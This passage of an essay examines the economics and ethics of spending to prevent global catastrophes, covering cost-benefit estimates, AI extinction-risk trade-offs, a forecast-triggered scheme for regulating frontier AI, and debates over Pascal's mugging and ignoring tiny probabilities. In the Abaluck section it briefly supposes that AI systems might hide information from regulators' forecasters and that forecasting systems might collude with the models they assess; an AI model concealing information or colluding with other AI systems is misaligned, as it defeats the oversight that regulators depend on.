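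Over a few centuries this seems plausible, especially since fertility is already below replacement in most high- and middle-income countries. It's much less plausible over the hundreds of thousands of years that make F so large. Groups with higher fertility would gradually become a larger share of the population, and growth would eventually meet some limit on land or energy. A war this century wouldn't change that limit unless it permanently ruined the land or the climate. The longer humanity is likely to last, the less a temporary fall in population should matter, and the more L depends on whether the disaster permanently damages institutions, values or the environment. There is little evidence about any of these, and an L of 6 percent would be enough to reverse the ranking.

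## Expected value and the price of reducing the risk

A government can't decide where to spend its money just by knowing which risk is worse, because the worse risk may be harder to reduce. Suppose one danger has a 5 percent chance of killing a billion people, and no known policy affects it. Another has a 0.01 percent chance of killing as many, and a new telescope would halve that chance. The government should consider funding the telescope and not spend money on the larger danger.

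The net benefit of a programme is

Δp × L − C,

where Δp is the reduction in the probability of the disaster, L is the loss if it happens and C is the cost of the programme. The level of the risk doesn't appear in the formula, but it does limit Δp, since nothing can cut a 0.3 percent risk by more than 0.3 percentage points. A programme breaks even when Δp equals C / L, whether the risk starts at 5 percent or at 0.3 percent.

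How much a measure reduces risk also depends on what else a government is doing. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley imagine a 10 percent chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread and a 10 percent chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 percent. Safer research would halve the first probability, and monitoring wastewater for new pathogens would halve the second. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point of risk, but adding the other would remove only another quarter of a point.

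With separate dangers, by contrast, removing one increases the benefit of removing another. If humanity faces two independent extinction risks of 50 percent each, removing one raises its chance of survival from 25 to 50 percent, and then removing the other raises it from 50 to 100 percent. This effect hardly matters for risks as small as the sample values.

### An example for one country

Consider a country of 340 million people, about the size of the United States, with a programme that cuts both sample risks by a tenth. Extinction falls from 0.3 to 0.27 percent, and mass death with survivors falls from 5.1 to 4.59 percent. If the country would suffer its proportional share of the deaths, and mass death kills a tenth of humanity, the programme saves

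extinction: 0.0003 × 340 million = 102,000 expected lives

mass death: 0.0051 × 0.1 × 340 million = about 173,000 expected lives.

To compare these lives with the cost, US agencies use the value of a statistical life, which they estimate from what people pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their own risk of dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently uses $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025.

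At this value, the reduction in mass death is worth about $2.5 trillion and the reduction in extinction about $1.4 trillion, for a total of $3.9 trillion, or $11,500 per citizen. If the deaths would otherwise occur 12 years from now on average, discounting lowers the total to $2.7 trillion at 3 percent a year and $1.7 trillion at 7 percent.

The value of a statistical life is estimated from small risks and can't sensibly be applied to large ones. Someone who pays $1,420 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk can't pay $14.2 million to avoid certain death. At that price the whole population would be worth about $4,800 trillion, some 170 times what the country produces in a year. The programme in the example lowers each citizen's risk by about 8 in 10,000, which isn't far outside the range economists have studied, but a reduction of 10 percentage points would be far outside it.

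The programme could pass this test and still be a poor use of money. If it cost $3 trillion, each life saved would cost about $11 million. If the government could save lives for $1 million each by treating heart disease, it should do that first.

The example's least supported assumption is that the programme cuts the risk of extinction by a tenth. Nobody has observed a programme that does this, and if the true effect were a hundredth, the benefit would fall from $3.9 trillion to $390 billion. On the other hand, the calculation counts only one country's citizens. Worldwide, the programme would save about 6.6 million lives in expectation, so some programmes that cost more than their benefit to one country would be a bargain if several countries shared the cost.

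### Counting only people alive today

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They combine Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years (10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war) into a total risk of 17 percent, or about 1.85 percent per decade. An average American would then have about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

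They propose a set of measures for the United States that includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, the waste-water network, arms-control work and research on AI safety. They expect these measures to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That reduction would save an expected 181,500 American lives.

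| | Cautious assumptions | More favourable assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in risk | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Discount rate | 7% a year | 3% a year |
| Benefit | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |
| Benefit divided by cost | 1.6 | 20 |

About 80 percent of the benefit would go to Americans who are already alive. Even on the cautious assumptions, their share is worth about $517 billion, which is more than the cost.

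The 0.1-point reduction is a judgment, which Shulman and Thornley defend by asking readers to imagine a large set of worlds that fit everything we know about ours, and to consider whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They think this condition is easy to meet. On the cautious assumptions, the measures break even if they prevent a catastrophe in about one world in 1,600, which means removing a thirtieth of the 1.85 percent risk. But if the risk were a tenth as large, the measures would have to remove a third of it to break even, which is a much stronger claim.

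The risk may be lower. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 9 percent chance by 2100 to events that kill only a tenth of humanity, so they would presumably give far less than 17 percent to events that kill 5 billion people. Also, Ord's figures for AI and pandemics are for existential catastrophes, which needn't kill 5 billion people.

The result also depends on how we value lives. Health economists often value a year of healthy life instead of a whole life. At $100,000 a year, the benefit is about $412 billion, which barely covers the cost. At $50,000, a threshold that American researchers have often used for medical treatments, the measures as a whole fail the cost-benefit test on the cautious assumptions, though Shulman and Thornley think many of them would still pass individually.

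Their best argument is in a footnote about ordinary pandemics. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. If such a pandemic comes about once a century, lowering the annual risk from 1 to 0.8 percent is worth $32 billion a year. The pandemic measures would cost about $30 billion a year, more than nine-tenths of the itemised budget. So the risk of another pandemic like COVID-19 may justify most of the spending, without any forecast of an unprecedented catastrophe.

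Some people who care about the far future object that this approach concedes too much. Many moral traditions treat the end of humanity as a special kind of loss, for reasons that concern both its past and its future, and a test that counts only present deaths leaves those reasons out. Shulman and Thornley reply that a democratic government can't impose heavy burdens that most citizens would reject, but they would let it spend whatever citizens are willing to pay for the sake of later generations. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley think is enough for large refuges where survivors could start to rebuild.

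Another objection is that cost-benefit analysis persuades civil servants but bores voters and politicians. Shulman and Thornley can answer that they are proposing a standard for what to fund, and that people may campaign for that funding with any argument they like. But cost-benefit analysis is less secure within government than it was when they wrote. ABC News (2026) reported that the US Environmental Protection Agency would no longer put a dollar value on the health benefits of its rules on fine particles and ozone, because it considers the estimates too uncertain. W. Kip Viscusi, who helped to develop the government's method of valuing such risks, told Planet Detroit that abandoning these statistics would undermine the rationale for all health and safety regulation. An agency that rejects these estimates as too uncertain is unlikely to accept a dollar value for preventing extinction.

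### An optimal budget for AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones tries to calculate how much a country should spend on AI risk alone. He starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of its GDP to limit a disease that killed roughly 0.3 percent of those at risk. He suggests that a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile if AI is at least as dangerous.

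In his model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for several years, and then face a single risk of extinction. Spending an amount x lowers that risk to

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx),

where δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α measures how quickly money removes it. In the baseline case, δ₀ is 1 percent, φ is a half, and the risk arrives after ten years. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones values the rest of an average American's life at $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption, and gives no weight to future generations.

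| Assumptions | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| Also counting future people equal in number to the present population | 29.5% |

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen parameters, including initial risks between 0 and 2 percent. The best budget averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs. In those runs, the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

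These budgets look too high for the assumptions behind them. Jones values eliminating all the removable risk in the baseline case at 60 percent of one year's GDP. Spread over ten years, that is 6 percent a year, so spending 15.8 percent a year to eliminate only two-thirds of that risk can't be right. The calculation seems to include the risk reduction from ten years of spending but only one year of lost consumption as the cost. If we count all ten years, the first dollar spent brings a benefit of about 42 cents, and the best budget in the baseline case is zero. Spending would be worthwhile only if the initial risk were above about 2.4 percent.

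This shows how much the case for spending depends on what the money achieves. It doesn't refute that case, since plenty of AI researchers give figures higher than 2.4 percent. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion is about 1.4 percent of a year's US GDP, and they expect it to lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. In Jones's baseline, the same sum would lower the risk by about 0.005 percentage points. The two analyses cover different risks. They use similar values for a life, but their estimates of the risk reduction per dollar differ about twentyfold. Neither estimate is based on data, and Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

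### Losses without a limit

Both calculations put a finite value on the loss. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman showed that a standard analysis can instead produce an infinite value. He called this result the dismal theorem.

Economists usually assume that an extra dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. On one common assumption, when consumption falls to a tenth of its present level, an extra dollar becomes 100 times as valuable, and when it falls to a hundredth, 10,000 times. If the first fall has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening and the second a 1 in a million chance, each adds 0.01 to the expected value of one more guaranteed dollar in the future. If every further tenfold fall is 100 times less likely than the last, each adds another 0.01, and the total grows without limit. Society should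 then give up almost everything it has today to secure a little more for the future. If every further fall is instead 1,000 times less likely, each adds a tenth as much as the one before, and the total is finite.

Whether the expected loss is finite depends on how quickly probabilities fall as outcomes get worse, and this is what we have the least evidence about. Weitzman argued that even if outcomes follow a bell curve, we have to estimate its width from a limited record. Allowing for that uncertainty makes extreme outcomes much more likely than they would be under a bell curve of known width, and their probabilities fall too slowly for the expected loss to be finite.

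William Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The probabilities of extreme outcomes must fall very slowly, and the value of an extra dollar must grow without limit as people approach zero consumption. Society must also be unable to see the disaster coming and change course. People don't give up nearly all their income to avoid tiny risks of death, which suggests that the second condition is false.

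Weitzman knew that setting a limit on the loss, for instance with the value of a statistical life, would remove the infinity. The loss of everyone in the example country would then be $4,800 trillion, and a 0.3 percent chance of it would be an expected loss of about $14 trillion. He argued that the answer then depends on a limit that is hard to justify with any precision. Nordhaus seems right that the infinity comes from the assumptions, but a weaker form of Weitzman's concern still applies, because the worst and least understood outcomes can make up most of the total expected loss.

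### Several catastrophes at once

Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that when programmes to avert catastrophes are large, a government can make a mistake by assessing each one separately and funding all that pass a cost-benefit test. It might do this, for example, with programmes on nuclear war, pandemics and AI.

In the simplest example, two catastrophes will each halve consumption at a future date unless someone prevents them. Preventing either one costs 35 percent of consumption, both now and at that date. If there were only one catastrophe, people would give up at most 33 percent to prevent it. When the other is also going to happen, they would give up to 40 percent, because they expect to be poorer and each remaining dollar matters more. Since 40 is more than 35, each prevention programme passes the test when the government evaluates it separately.

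But people would give up only 60 percent, not 80, to prevent both. After paying for the first programme, they have less left, and they would pay at most 33 percent of the remainder for the second, which costs 35 percent. Preventing exactly one catastrophe is best, with welfare of −4.62 in the model's units, compared with −4.73 for preventing both and −5 for preventing neither.

Starting with the programme that has the greatest benefit relative to its cost can be a mistake. Martin and Pindyck describe three catastrophes, of which the first is by far the best one to prevent if the government can prevent only one, but the best policy overall is to prevent the second and third and accept the first.

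All this matters only when the costs or losses are large relative to the whole economy. Shulman and Thornley's measures would cost about 0.14 percent of US GDP a year, which would hardly affect what the country could afford next. A country that acted on Jones's figure of 15.8 percent for AI would have to reconsider the rest of its safety spending.

### The costs of caution

Reducing a risk can take more than money, because a government that slows a dangerous technology also delays its benefits. In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for the growth that AI might bring.

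In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by a rate g each year, at the price of a yearly extinction risk δ. It is worth continuing as long as

δ × v ≤ g,

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For the United States today, v is about 6. If AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent annual risk, people should continue until v reaches 10. If the risk is 2 percent, they should never start, because 2 percent times 6 is already more than 10 percent.

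How soon v reaches 10 depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a parameter γ. At γ = 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar, and at γ = 2 it cuts the value to a quarter. With γ = 1, people should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have taken a 4 percent risk.

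In a second model, people face the extinction risk only once, when they adopt AI. Growth then rises from 2 to 10 percent a year. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting.

| γ | AI raises growth only | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Even infinite consumption would raise the 4.9 percent only to 7.1 percent, because at γ = 2 there is an upper limit to how good consumption can make a life. Longer lives make a much greater difference, since they offset the risk of death directly.

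The second model allows only a choice between adopting AI now and never adopting it. If waiting five years would make AI much safer, waiting could be better than either. Jones also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of people. Giving weight to the future generations that would never exist if humanity went extinct lowers the acceptable risk, unless AI would also lengthen their lives.

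If a technology would halve the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year as soon as it arrived, delaying it by one year would lead to about 30 million more deaths. Counting only people alive today, that equals the expected deaths from a 0.37 percent chance of extinction, which is more than the whole sample value. But this assumes an immediate and enormous medical benefit. Many of those 30 million people would also be old, so each would lose fewer years than the average victim of extinction. If the technology instead lowered deaths by 1 percent, cutting extinction risk by less than 0.01 percentage points would be enough to justify a year's delay.

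Some safety measures also raise another risk. Research on dangerous viruses may help to prevent a pandemic or start one, and a country that slows its own AI companies may hand the lead to a less careful rival. The formula for net benefit then needs another term:

(reduction in risk A × loss from A) − (increase in risk B × loss from B) − cost.

Suppose a measure cuts extinction risk from 0.3 to 0.27 percent but makes mass death more likely. If only present lives count, the gain disappears when the risk of mass death with a 10 percent toll rises from 5.1 to 5.4 percent, or when the risk of mass death with a 50 percent toll rises by 0.06 percentage points. Such small side effects would be almost impossible to detect, which is a good reason to prefer measures that reduce several dangers at once.

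### Forecasts as a trigger for regulation

If caution is expensive, it makes sense to save it for when the danger is high. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Jason Abaluck (2026) proposes doing this for AI by using forecasts of disaster to trigger safety requirements. Many existing safety policies instead require a company to act once its model has shown a dangerous ability, but by then it may be too late.

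A government agency or its contractor would build several forecasting systems from different companies' AI models. The systems would have read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI company. They would run inside a secure environment that releases only the forecasts and sealed explanations for the regulator. Each system would estimate the chance of specific disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the company continued as planned. If the chance rose above a threshold, the company would have to pause. It could resume once the estimated chance of disaster if it resumed had stayed low enough for a fixed period.

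The questions would be as precise as those on a betting market. In one of Abaluck's examples, OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 before June 2028 without stronger protections against biological misuse. The systems would forecast whether, in that case, a biological incident would kill at least a million people by June 2029, with access to the model as a substantial cause.

Abaluck doesn't set a threshold for action. He thinks a 10 percent chance of extinction within a year would clearly require action, but that much lower figures might justify a pause too. Cost-benefit analysis could supply a number, but a conditional forecast gives only the chance of disaster if the company goes ahead. To decide whether to stop the company, a regulator also needs the chance of disaster if it doesn't go ahead.

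Suppose the chance of the million-death incident is 1 percent if a company releases its model. If a rival would soon release a similar one anyway, a pause might lower the chance only to 0.8 percent, saving an expected 2,000 lives, worth about $28 billion at the US figure. If there is no such rival and a pause lowers the chance to 0.1 percent, it saves an expected 9,000 lives, worth about $128 billion. A pause that costs $50 billion in delayed benefits is worth it only in the second case, although the conditional forecast is 1 percent in both. Abaluck acknowledges that forecasts of a policy's effects are more relevant in principle, but he considers them too dependent on the details of each policy and would use conditional forecasts to show that some action is needed.

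The companies, or their AI systems, might hide information from the forecasters, and the forecasting systems might collude with the models they are supposed to assess. Abaluck suggests audits, heavy penalties for concealment and a varied set of forecasters whose identities the companies don't know. He also wants the forecasting systems to first demonstrate their accuracy against human forecasters on events that happen often enough to score, such as the release dates and test results of new models.

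The forecasts that matter most would be much harder to check. If a company pauses because of a forecast of disaster, nobody learns whether the disaster would have happened otherwise. A system would therefore lose no accuracy points for raising false alarms, but every unnecessary pause would leave the public worse off.

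## Whether very small probabilities may be ignored

A regulator that makes an AI company pause may noticeably change the chance of disaster, but a private donor usually can't. Some philosophers think that chances as small as the donor's chance of preventing a disaster shouldn't count at all.

Few people who think very small probabilities may be ignored would say this of the sample value for extinction, a 0.3 percent risk by 2050. Averaged over the years to 2050, that risk is slightly higher than an average American's yearly risk of dying in a car accident, which governments reduce with speed limits and seat-belt laws. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* agrees with Greaves and MacAskill that wearing a seat belt isn't fanatical, but denies that this justifies arbitrary sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance of a very large payoff.

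One person's effect on the risk is far smaller than one in a million. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion of measures would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. If the effect is proportional to the spending, a $4,000 donation lowers it by 1 in 100 billion. With 5 billion lives at stake, that saves 0.05 expected lives. The same money could save about one child from malaria, according to an estimate cited in Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism*. But if the catastrophe were extinction and would prevent 10^14 future lives, the donation would save 1,000 expected lives. A donor who maximises expected value should then let the child die and fund the measures, even though her money will almost certainly not affect whether the catastrophe happens.

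### St Petersburg and Pascal's mugging

Nicolaus Bernoulli introduced the best-known puzzle of this kind in the early eighteenth century. In the St Petersburg game, as Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, describes it, someone flips a fair coin until it lands on heads and wins 2^n dollars, where n is the number of flips. The expected winnings are

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

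The expected winnings have no limit, so a player who maximises them should pay any price to play. Yet three-quarters of players win 4 dollars or less, and only 1 in 512 wins more than 1,000 dollars.

Extra dollars matter less to someone who is already rich, but this doesn't settle the question when the prizes are lives saved, because the millionth person's life is worth as much as the first's.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) describes a case that involves only finite values. An unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal values the 10 livres in it at one happy day. He thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his promise. The mugger therefore offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal hands over the wallet because the expected gain is 100 happy days and he gives up only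 one.

Baumann (2009) replies in *Counting on numbers* that Pascal should trust the mugger less as the promise grows. If doubling the promised reward always at least halves Pascal's credence that he will receive it, larger promises never raise the expected gain. But Kosonen points out that if Pascal keeps any fixed credence, however small, that the mugger can and will deliver whatever he promises, the mugger can raise the offer until it is worth accepting.

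Baumann's reply also depends on the mugger choosing the prize. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the prize comes from published estimates of how long the Earth will stay habitable. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will kill everyone. The brewery that makes the pub's beer is also developing the only vaccine, and it needs another 2 pounds to pay its electricity bill. The descendant gives the plague a 1 in a billion chance and the rest of the story a 1 in a million chance. With 10 quadrillion future lives at stake, buying the stranger a pint saves ten expected lives. The descendant objects that humanity is 99 percent likely to die out early from some other cause. That still leaves a tenth of an expected life, or about 2,000 days (the mugger mistakenly says 200), so he buys the pint.

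### A chain of small trades

There is also an argument for favouring tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs that doesn't assume expected value. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying man with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9 percent. The man accepts, and the devil keeps making the same kind of offer, each time multiplying the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999.

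| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 9,206 | 10^9,206 | Just under 1 in 10,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | Less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each trade seems worthwhile on its own, but after 50,000 of them the man has exchanged a certain year of life for a tiny chance of a much longer life, and he dies that night.

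The argument has two premises. The first is that a large enough increase in the prize can always make up for some small proportional fall in its probability. The second is transitivity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Together they imply fanaticism, the view that a chance of a large enough prize, however tiny the chance, is better than a modest good that is guaranteed. Beckstead and Thomas call nearly the same view recklessness.

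Anyone who rejects recklessness must therefore reject one of the premises. Beckstead and Thomas call rejecting the first premise "timidity". At some point in the chain, a timid person refuses to accept a tiny loss of probability in exchange for a larger prize, no matter how large that prize is.

Someone who gives up transitivity instead can say that every trade is an improvement and that the first ticket is still better than the last. But the devil could let her trade all the way to the last ticket, charge her a fee to return to the first, and start again. She could avoid this by planning ahead and stopping partway, though she would then be turning down a ticket she considers better than her own. Beckstead and Thomas aren't inclined to abandon transitivity, but they think it reasonable for readers to take the idea more seriously, since they found new problems for recklessness and timidity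 but none for this view.

### Accepting fanaticism

Wilkinson accepts fanaticism, partly because he distrusts people's instincts about small probabilities. He cites a study in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In another experiment, people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss. If people often treat 1 percent as zero, we shouldn't trust their feeling that 1 in a billion is zero very much.

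The philosopher Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that people shouldn't maximise expected value because they live only once. He warns that someone who always accepts long shots will very probably end up poor and near death. A person who took a 1 in a billion gamble every day for 80 years would have about a 1 in 34,000 chance of ever winning. Wilkinson replies that this is a better argument about one's own life than about morality, since how well the world goes depends on many people's decisions. If all 8.2 billion people took one such gamble, and the gambles were independent, about eight would win.

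Fanaticism has stranger consequences when the possible prizes have no limit. Suppose someone holds tickets for two separate St Petersburg games with prizes in happy days. However many days she wins in the first game, she would give them up for the unplayed second ticket, because its expected value is infinite. Yet the tickets were equally good before either game was played. Beckstead and Thomas show that any reckless theory must either accept something like this or deny that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

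They also show that reckless people will prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite good. They imagine descendants of ours who are nearly certain that infinite payoffs are impossible, and who can either build a utopia or research ways to achieve an infinite payoff. If these people are reckless, they will probably spend nearly everything on the research, even as it keeps failing.

A fanatic can reply that this makes little difference today, because preventing extinction is a good idea either way. If anyone can achieve an infinite payoff, it is most likely to be a surviving and flourishing civilisation. Beckstead and Thomas take this reply seriously, but it gives odd reasons for ordinary decisions. The main reason not to smoke would be to live long enough for someone to discover how to give people infinite value, and avoiding lung cancer would be a minor reason.

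The reply also does little to answer Balfour's mugger, who warns Pascal that he will face a mugging every waking moment. One route to the shops passes an embassy, where Pascal might crash into a diplomat who is on the way to sign a peace treaty. Pascal answers that the other shop's bright orange packaging might provoke some future leader into a rash decision. He would like to treat the two risks as equal and ignore them, but the mugger points out that they are very unlikely to be exactly equal, and that with so much at stake even the smallest difference determines which option he should choose.

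### Thresholds

Bernoulli suggested in 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. The naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon later set the threshold at 1 in 10,000. In the St Petersburg game, this excludes every prize above 8,192 dollars, since the next one has a 1 in 16,384 chance. The thirteen remaining prizes each add one dollar to the expected value, so the game is worth 13 dollars, which seems much more sensible than the infinite value it has without the threshold.

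The chance of winning some prize above 8,192 dollars is 1 in 8,192, which is above Buffon's threshold. Whether the player may ignore those prizes under his rule depends on whether the player considers their probabilities separately or together.

The same problem makes the rule useless for extinction. The sample value of 0.3 percent is 30 times Buffon's threshold, but if an analyst divides it into 100 equally likely scenarios, such as particular pathogens released from particular laboratories, each has a probability of 0.003 percent and the rule ignores them all. An analyst can also divide the risk by time. Until 2050 it is 0.0125 percent a year, just above the threshold, but only about 0.001 percent a month. If the 0.3 percent covered 75 years, the risk would be 0.004 percent a year, and the rule would ignore even the yearly risks. It would also ignore a 5.4 percent risk of mass death if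 an analyst divided it into 1,000 equally likely scenarios. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that any approach that ignores improbable possibilities depends in this way on how they are divided.

The philosopher Nicholas Smith defends ignoring small probabilities on practical grounds. Everyone agrees that a person may ignore an outcome with zero probability. Since nobody can calculate probabilities exactly, he argues, any usable rule needs a margin of error, so people may also ignore outcomes with a probability just above zero. Wilkinson objects that the new rule would need its own margin of error. If people may ignore anything below 1 in 10,000, they may also ignore anything below 2 in 10,000, then 3 in 10,000, and eventually everything. Smith seems to prefer a flexible threshold. When there are finitely many possible outcomes, he would set it below the probability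 of the least likely one. This avoids Wilkinson's objection but no longer rules out fanaticism.

Kosonen compares several ways to repair the threshold. One, tail discounting, solves the splitting problem. It ranks all possible outcomes from worst to best, ignores the worst 1 in 10,000 of the probability and the best 1 in 10,000, except to break ties, and takes the expected value of the rest. If the 100 extinction scenarios are the worst outcomes, it drops only the worst three or so, and about 0.29 percentage points of the risk still count. If the analyst splits the scenarios further, the rule drops more of them, but the total probability it drops stays the same.

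Tail discounting stops Bostrom's mugger, whose magical reward is far out in the best tail, but not Balfour's. Most of the extinction risk is above the threshold, so the rule counts the 1 in a quadrillion reduction from buying a pint, as it would count the $4,000 donor's 1 in 100 billion. The rule also hardly affects the expected number of future lives. If humanity has a 0.1 percent chance of lasting a billion years, dropping the best 0.01 percent of outcomes leaves nine-tenths of the expected lives. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen argues that people who ignore small probabilities can still be longtermists.

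State discounting, a stricter alternative, ignores states of the world that are too unlikely, including the one in which the pint saves humanity. This stops both muggers, but it brings back the splitting problem, since somebody has to decide what counts as one state.

Every threshold also creates a sudden jump. Under Buffon's threshold, the dying man would accept 9,205 of the devil's trades, which would leave him about a 1 in 10,000 chance of living past that night, and then refuse the next trade, although it is just like the others. Near the threshold, tail discounting gives more weight to a tiny increase in probability than to any increase in the prize. It can rank a chance of creating one life above a chance of creating 10^80 lives, even when the second chance is only a few trillionths of a percentage point smaller.

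Beckstead and Thomas suggest that a vague threshold for ignoring small probabilities might make this problem less serious, where "vague" means vague like the number of hairs below which a man is bald. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of the rule either gives verdicts much like the fanatic's or produces circular preferences, and that letting the threshold change with the context doesn't help.

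Kosonen thinks that money pumps, which are series of choices that lead to a sure loss, pose an especially difficult challenge to ignoring small probabilities. For example, suppose a donor ignores probabilities below 1 in 10,000. She will choose between two projects if a coin lands on heads. One project saves a life for certain, and the other has a 1 in 6,000 chance of saving a million. Before the toss, the second project's chance is only 1 in 12,000, so she ignores it and pays a small fee to commit herself to the first. If the coin lands on heads, the chance rises to 1 in 6,000, and she pays another fee to switch to the second project. She has then paid two fees for a project she could have chosen without paying either. If the coin lands on tails, she has still lost the first fee.

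She could avoid this by resolving to keep to her first plan. But if the coin then landed heads, she would have to save one life while believing that the other project was much better, and her only reason would be a coin toss that was already over.

### When everyone ignores a small share

The stricter thresholds also fail when many people follow them. Suppose a pollutant gives each person in the world an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of dying. Everyone who uses Buffon's threshold would accept this in return for a slightly cheaper product. But with 8.2 billion people, a government could be practically certain that about 410,000 would die. Kosonen notes in *Discounting Small Probabilities Solves the Intrapersonal Addition Paradox* that ignoring small probabilities for each individual can give a different answer from ignoring them for the whole population. A supporter of the threshold must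 therefore sometimes reject a policy that everyone prefers.

A similar problem arises for people who could help to prevent a catastrophe. If 100 million people each gave $4,000, they could pay for Shulman and Thornley's measures, which would save 5 million expected lives and lower the risk by ten times Buffon's threshold. But each gift would lower the risk by only 1 in 100 billion, and if each person treats that as zero, nobody gives. Kosonen calls such cases Each-We Dilemmas, because each person follows the rule correctly but the group does badly by the rule's own standard.

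One response is for a donor to ask whether everyone's contributions together would have a large enough effect, and to do her part if they would. She could still refuse Bostrom's mugger, because the chance that he has magic powers would remain 1 in 10 quadrillion even if a billion people paid him. A billion donations to vaccine research, by contrast, could achieve far more than one donation.

It's hard to say who belongs to the group, though. If it includes everyone who could give, a donor must act as if she were part of a huge effort even when nobody else gives. If it includes only those who will actually give, the first donors have no reason to start. Governments largely avoid this difficulty because they can tax 100 million people and decide for all of them at once. This makes the threshold a much weaker excuse for a government than for a private donor.

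### A ceiling on value

A timid person can also refuse the devil's trades without ignoring any probability, if there is a limit to how good an outcome can be. Economists call this bounded utility. As the number of happy years or lives grows, each addition matters less, and the total value approaches a ceiling. If the ceiling is a million times the value of one happy day, a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of any reward is worth at most a ten-billionth of a happy day, which is too little for Pascal to hand over his wallet.

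The ceiling on an outcome's value has to be low to rule out gambles whose odds are long but less extreme. If a 1 in a billion chance of any outcome must never be better than saving one life for certain, no outcome can be worth more than a billion times as much as saving that life. Saving all 8.2 billion people alive today would then be worth at most a billion times as much as saving one, even before considering future generations.

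Bounded utility can also make decisions depend on remote facts. If the value of everything in the universe counts towards the upper bound, and distant galaxies are full of happy people, total utility may already be close to the bound. Preventing extinction on Earth would then add almost no utility. Wilkinson develops an older version of this objection, in which a person has to study ancient Egypt before deciding what to do today, because the happier the ancient Egyptians were, the closer the total already is to the bound.

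Beckstead and Thomas use a coin toss to illustrate what happens near the ceiling. One option gives 10^10 years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The other gives 10^80 years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10^10 years is already very close to the ceiling, the extra second of misery outweighs all the additional years, although no tiny probability is involved.

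Applying the ceiling only to the difference a person's own choice makes would remove the Egyptians from the calculation, but it wouldn't change the coin toss. Kosonen adds that if the value of an outcome is the sum of people's wellbeing, a bounded theory can recommend an option that is better for nobody and worse for some people.

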